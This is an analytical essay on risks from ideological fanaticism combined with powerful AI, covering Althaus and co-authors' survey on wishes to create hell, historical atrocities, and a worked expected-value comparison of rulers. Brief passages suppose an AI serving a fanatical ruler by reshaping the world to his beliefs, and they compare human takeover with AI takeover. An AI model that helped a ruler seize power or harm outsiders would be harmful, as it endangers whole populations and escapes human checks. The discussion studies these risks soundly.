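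Althaus and his co-authors prefer this approach to classifying governments because they think fanatics create totalitarian states more often than the reverse. Hitler set out his racial theories in *Mein Kampf* in 1925, eight years before he took power, and Lenin called for a bloody war of extermination in 1906. Totalitarian governments caused 138 million (almost 80 percent) of the 174 million deaths that Althaus and his co-authors attribute to fanatics. With powerful enough AI, a few fanatics might not need to control a state.

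Fanaticism would also make it harder for outsiders to bargain. People who value pleasure and people who value wisdom could build a society with plenty of both, but no compromise could satisfy both Jews and a movement that wanted no Jews to exist. A fanatic's promises are also less believable than his threats, because the other side knows he considers them evil. Hitler signed a non-aggression pact with Stalin in 1939 and invaded the Soviet Union less than two years later.

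Some alignment researchers have proposed that AI should do what its user would want after learning more and thinking longer. A wise AI adviser of this kind might persuade a ruler to become more tolerant, but Althaus and his co-authors doubt that it would help with a fanatic. They imagine a theocratic leader in 2040 who has had thousands of people tortured and executed. If he learned that his religion was false, he would have to accept that his life's work had been a series of pointless atrocities. He might much prefer an AI that made the world fit his beliefs, and one that served his wishes might do so.

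History offers some evidence that a regime's fanaticism matters more than the content of its ideology. In 1977, the Soviet Union and Democratic Kampuchea both professed Marxism-Leninism, but Leonid Brezhnev's government imprisoned dissidents while Pol Pot's was killing a fifth of Cambodia's people. Apartheid South Africa and Nazi Germany both ranked people by descent, but South Africa's government had no plan to exterminate the black majority. However, South African mines and farms depended on black workers, so fanaticism only partly explains that difference.

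The content of an ideology still matters in this theory, because dividing people into good and evil means deciding who belongs on each side. A fanatical communist could regard a Vietnamese peasant as a comrade, but a fanatical Khmer nationalist could not. The rulers' certainty affects how far they will go, while their creed affects whether they target an outsider and whether he can do anything to prevent it.

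Althaus and his co-authors consider religious fanatics the most worrying potential source of lasting punishment, because Christianity and Islam both have a doctrine of hell. They know of no serious theologian who has proposed building a hell, and most believers would call the idea blasphemous because they believe only God may judge. The danger would come from people who misunderstood their religion or used it as an excuse, and who had technology that could keep a mind alive and in pain indefinitely.

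### A survey on eternal punishment

Althaus and his co-authors surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries to find out how common such wishes are, and analysed the answers of 1,084. They left out people who failed either of two attention checks, did not say they had answered honestly or gave an impossible age. They also asked what share of humanity deserved extremely happy lives and what share deserved unbearable pain forever, and excluded anyone whose two answers added up to more than 110 percent.

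The rates below count only people who agreed with a statement (at least 5 on a scale of 1 to 7), said that at least 1 percent of humanity deserved extreme pain, and said that this pain should last "forever."

| Statement | United States, Britain, Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia, Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| If hell did not exist, we should create it to punish all evil people | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have a system that makes deserving people feel unbearable pain forever | 8–11% | 19–24% |
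| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

*David Althaus's Shortform* describes an earlier pilot in which 22 percent of religious participants at least tentatively agreed that people should create hell if it did not exist. That figure comes from a single question, which probably explains why it is higher than the later figures for the United States and Britain. On the hell question alone, 18 to 20 percent agreed in the later British and American samples, and 51 to 57 percent agreed in the other four countries.

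The gap between the single question and the full set shows how inconsistent many answers were. In Pakistan, 51 percent wanted to create hell, but only 25 percent also chose "forever", and 10.5 percent also said that at least 1 percent of humanity deserved it. Only 13 percent of the Pakistanis surveyed had passed the checks.

A reader commenting on *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* pointed out a figure suggesting that a quarter of Chinese respondents thought at least 58 percent of humanity deserved eternal pain. One of the researchers replied that it came from the unfiltered data and that the filtered figure was 10 percent. The reader took such a large drop as a sign that many Chinese participants had answered carelessly, so even the filtered answers might be less reliable than the British and American ones.

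Random clicking cannot explain the results by itself, because it would pull the rates down. Someone who clicked at random would have a 3 in 7 chance of agreeing with the statement and a 1 in 11 chance of choosing "forever", and would almost always say at least 1 percent. The combined chance is about 4 percent, well below every rate in the table. A greater problem is people who read quickly, noticed that the question was about evil people and chose whatever sounded harshest. They would give consistent answers without having thought about what "forever" meant.

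Comparisons between countries are even less reliable. Althaus and his co-authors recruited the main British and American samples through one online service and the samples in the other four countries through another. The two services attracted different people even within the United States, where 39 percent of one sample and about 14 percent of the other described themselves as atheist or agnostic. If the 1,084 people were spread evenly, each country would have about 180, and a rate of 15 percent would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. The survey gives little reason to believe that Chinese people in general are more vengeful than Americans.

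It also provides only weak evidence about which kind of ideology goes with such wishes. Wanting to create hell correlated at 0.37 with the view that society should always enforce one's own core principles, whether or not others agreed, and at 0.30 with insisting on respect for one's own group. A universalist fanatic would be more likely to hold the first view strongly, but the two correlations are close and neither is high.

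### Atrocities without fanatics

A commenter on the forum version of *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* objects that people can commit atrocities without much ideology, as the Mongols did. The Mongols simply wanted to conquer their enemies and did not consider them evil. They often spared cities that surrendered and massacred those that resisted.

Mongol rule in northern China also shows that a ruler's indifference does little to protect people who are not useful to him. Around 1230, some Mongols proposed emptying the region of its farmers and turning it into pasture. Yelü Chucai, an adviser to the ruler Ögedei, persuaded him that taxing the farmers would bring in large amounts of silver, silk and grain every year. Ögedei would not have had this reason to keep the farmers if he had owned machines that produced all of these goods.

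Other critics point to the harm that liberal states have done abroad. Indonesia's anticommunist massacres of 1965–66, which the United States encouraged and supported, killed between 500,000 and a million people. The United States also backed coups against elected governments in Iran in 1953, Guatemala in 1954 and Chile in 1973 (Althaus et al.). Defenders of liberalism reply that these acts violated liberal principles, that officials therefore had to hide them, and that a free press and elections later helped to expose them. Communists say something similar about Stalin, so it is fairer to judge both doctrines by how governments professing them usually acted.

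By that test, liberal democracies have a much better record at home, but their record abroad compares less well. The United States helped overthrow Guatemala's elected government in 1954, and Guatemalans could not vote in American elections. Liberalism is also a universalist doctrine, and some of the Americans involved believed they were protecting freedom for everyone. A universal aim can therefore make harm to outsiders look justified even in a democracy whose leaders are not unusually cruel.

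### The ruler's own character

In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Tom Davidson argues that a person who used AI to seize the world would probably be worse than average, and more likely to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, psychopathy and a readiness to manipulate people). Such a person might also be sadistic or vengeful, which Davidson considers less likely in an AI. Davidson only leans towards the title's conclusion, but his argument about character applies to any would-be world ruler, whatever their ideology.

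Davidson thinks a ruler with these traits might behave better once secure. Such people often mistreat others to get something, and a ruler who already had complete power and enormous wealth would have less to gain. This reasoning applies to a ruler who is merely selfish, but not to one who enjoys cruelty or wants revenge.

Someone who took power with AI might also need different talents from Hitler or Stalin, who had to intimidate rivals and win over mass movements. Understanding the technology early might matter more in an AI takeover. The path to power could then select less strongly for cruelty, though there are no cases to test this on.

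In the comments under *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one reader argues that a human ruler would at least keep people alive, because beyond their physical needs, people mostly want things from other people, such as love or fear, and a ruler could not get these if everyone else were dead. Another reader replies that an AI companion could be funnier, friendlier and more attractive than any human, so a dictator might not miss the rest of us. The second reader thinks that a Hitler without any constraints might have killed more than 95 percent of humanity. Germans made up about 3.5 percent of the world's population in 1940, so sparing only them would have meant killing about 96.5 percent.

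If the first reader is right, a ruler needs some people, but they need not be foreigners. An ethnonationalist could get all the love and fear he wanted from his own nation. A universalist might want converts from every people, since their approval would confirm that his creed was true for everyone. That would give outsiders a small advantage under a universalist, but they would have to keep showing their approval.

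Character and ideology have usually worked together. Althaus and his co-authors suggest that cruel people are drawn to creeds that justify cruelty, and that these creeds bring them followers who are often sincere and sometimes ready to die. A leader who depended on such followers could not completely ignore their beliefs. If machines replaced the followers, he could drop the doctrine whenever it got in his way, and his private character would matter more.

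A cynical ruler would then treat outsiders in much the same way whichever doctrine he had used to gain power. Whether his cynicism would be better for them depends on the doctrine he would otherwise have believed. Althaus and his co-authors think that a galaxy or two would satisfy most selfish people, while someone with a moral cause may always want more. They quote Jeremy Bentham, who wrote that conscience never stops fanaticism because fanaticism "has pressed conscience into service". Outsiders might therefore prefer a selfish leader to a sincere Nazi, but a sincere and tolerant universalist would be better than either.

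### A comparison with invented numbers

These considerations conflict, and a simple calculation shows which of them could change the ranking. Suppose a good life for an outsider is worth 1, a subordinate life 0.3, death 0, and lasting punishment −10, because it is far worse than death. The probabilities below are invented.

| What happens to an outsider | Value | Chance under a universalist ruler | Chance under an ethnonationalist ruler |
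|---|---|---|---|
| Good life | 1 | 40% | 10% |
| Subordinate life | 0.3 | 45% | 50% |
| Death | 0 | 14% | 39% |
| Lasting punishment | −10 | 1% | 1% |
| **Expected score** | | **0.435** | **0.15** |

The universalist's score is 0.40 × 1 + 0.45 × 0.3 + 0.14 × 0 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.435. The ethnonationalist scores much lower because he is far more likely to kill outsiders and far less likely to give them good lives.

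Suppose the universalist is more likely to punish people forever and less likely, by the same amount, to kill them. If *p* is the chance that he punishes them forever, his score is 0.535 − 10*p*, which falls below 0.15 once *p* passes 3.85 percent. An increase of less than 3 percentage points in the chance of the worst outcome would therefore cancel a large advantage in everything else.

The chance of eternal punishment would be close to 3.85 percent if 15 percent of potential rulers wanted it and about one in four of those would carry it out. Fifteen percent is near the middle of the survey's rates for the six countries. If only one in fifteen would carry it out, the chance would be 1 percent, as in the table. Nobody knows the real proportion, and a ruler selected for ruthlessness might be quite unlike the people who answer online surveys.

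Someone who considered lasting punishment even worse would judge the two rulers almost entirely by their chances of inflicting it. If it scored −1,000, the universalist would be the worse choice if his chance exceeded the ethnonationalist's by more than about 0.03 percentage points. Nobody can estimate such chances that precisely, so a person with these values could not confidently rank the two kinds of ruler and would do better to look for signs of vengefulness in either.

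The ranking is less sensitive to how people value assimilation. Suppose all the good lives under the universalist require people to give up their language and religion, while those under the ethnonationalist do not. The universalist still scores higher unless an assimilated life is worth less than about 0.29, which is slightly below the value of a subordinate life. Some people would value it that low, particularly if their religion mattered more to them than their legal rights.

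Doubt about whether the rulers believe what they profess narrows the gap between the scores but does not reverse it. If each ruler has a 50% chance of being a cynic, and cynics treat outsiders the same way whatever they profess, the gap falls from 0.285 to about 0.14.

The ranking could reverse for some distant peoples. If the ethnonationalist had no use for a people's land and no particular hatred of them, much of their 39 percent chance of death might become a chance of being left alone to live well. Shifting 29 percentage points from the first outcome to the second would raise his score to 0.44, just above the universalist's. A victorious Nazi Germany might thus have been worse than a victorious Soviet Union for Poles but better for Peruvians, at least as long as Germans did not want to settle in Peru.
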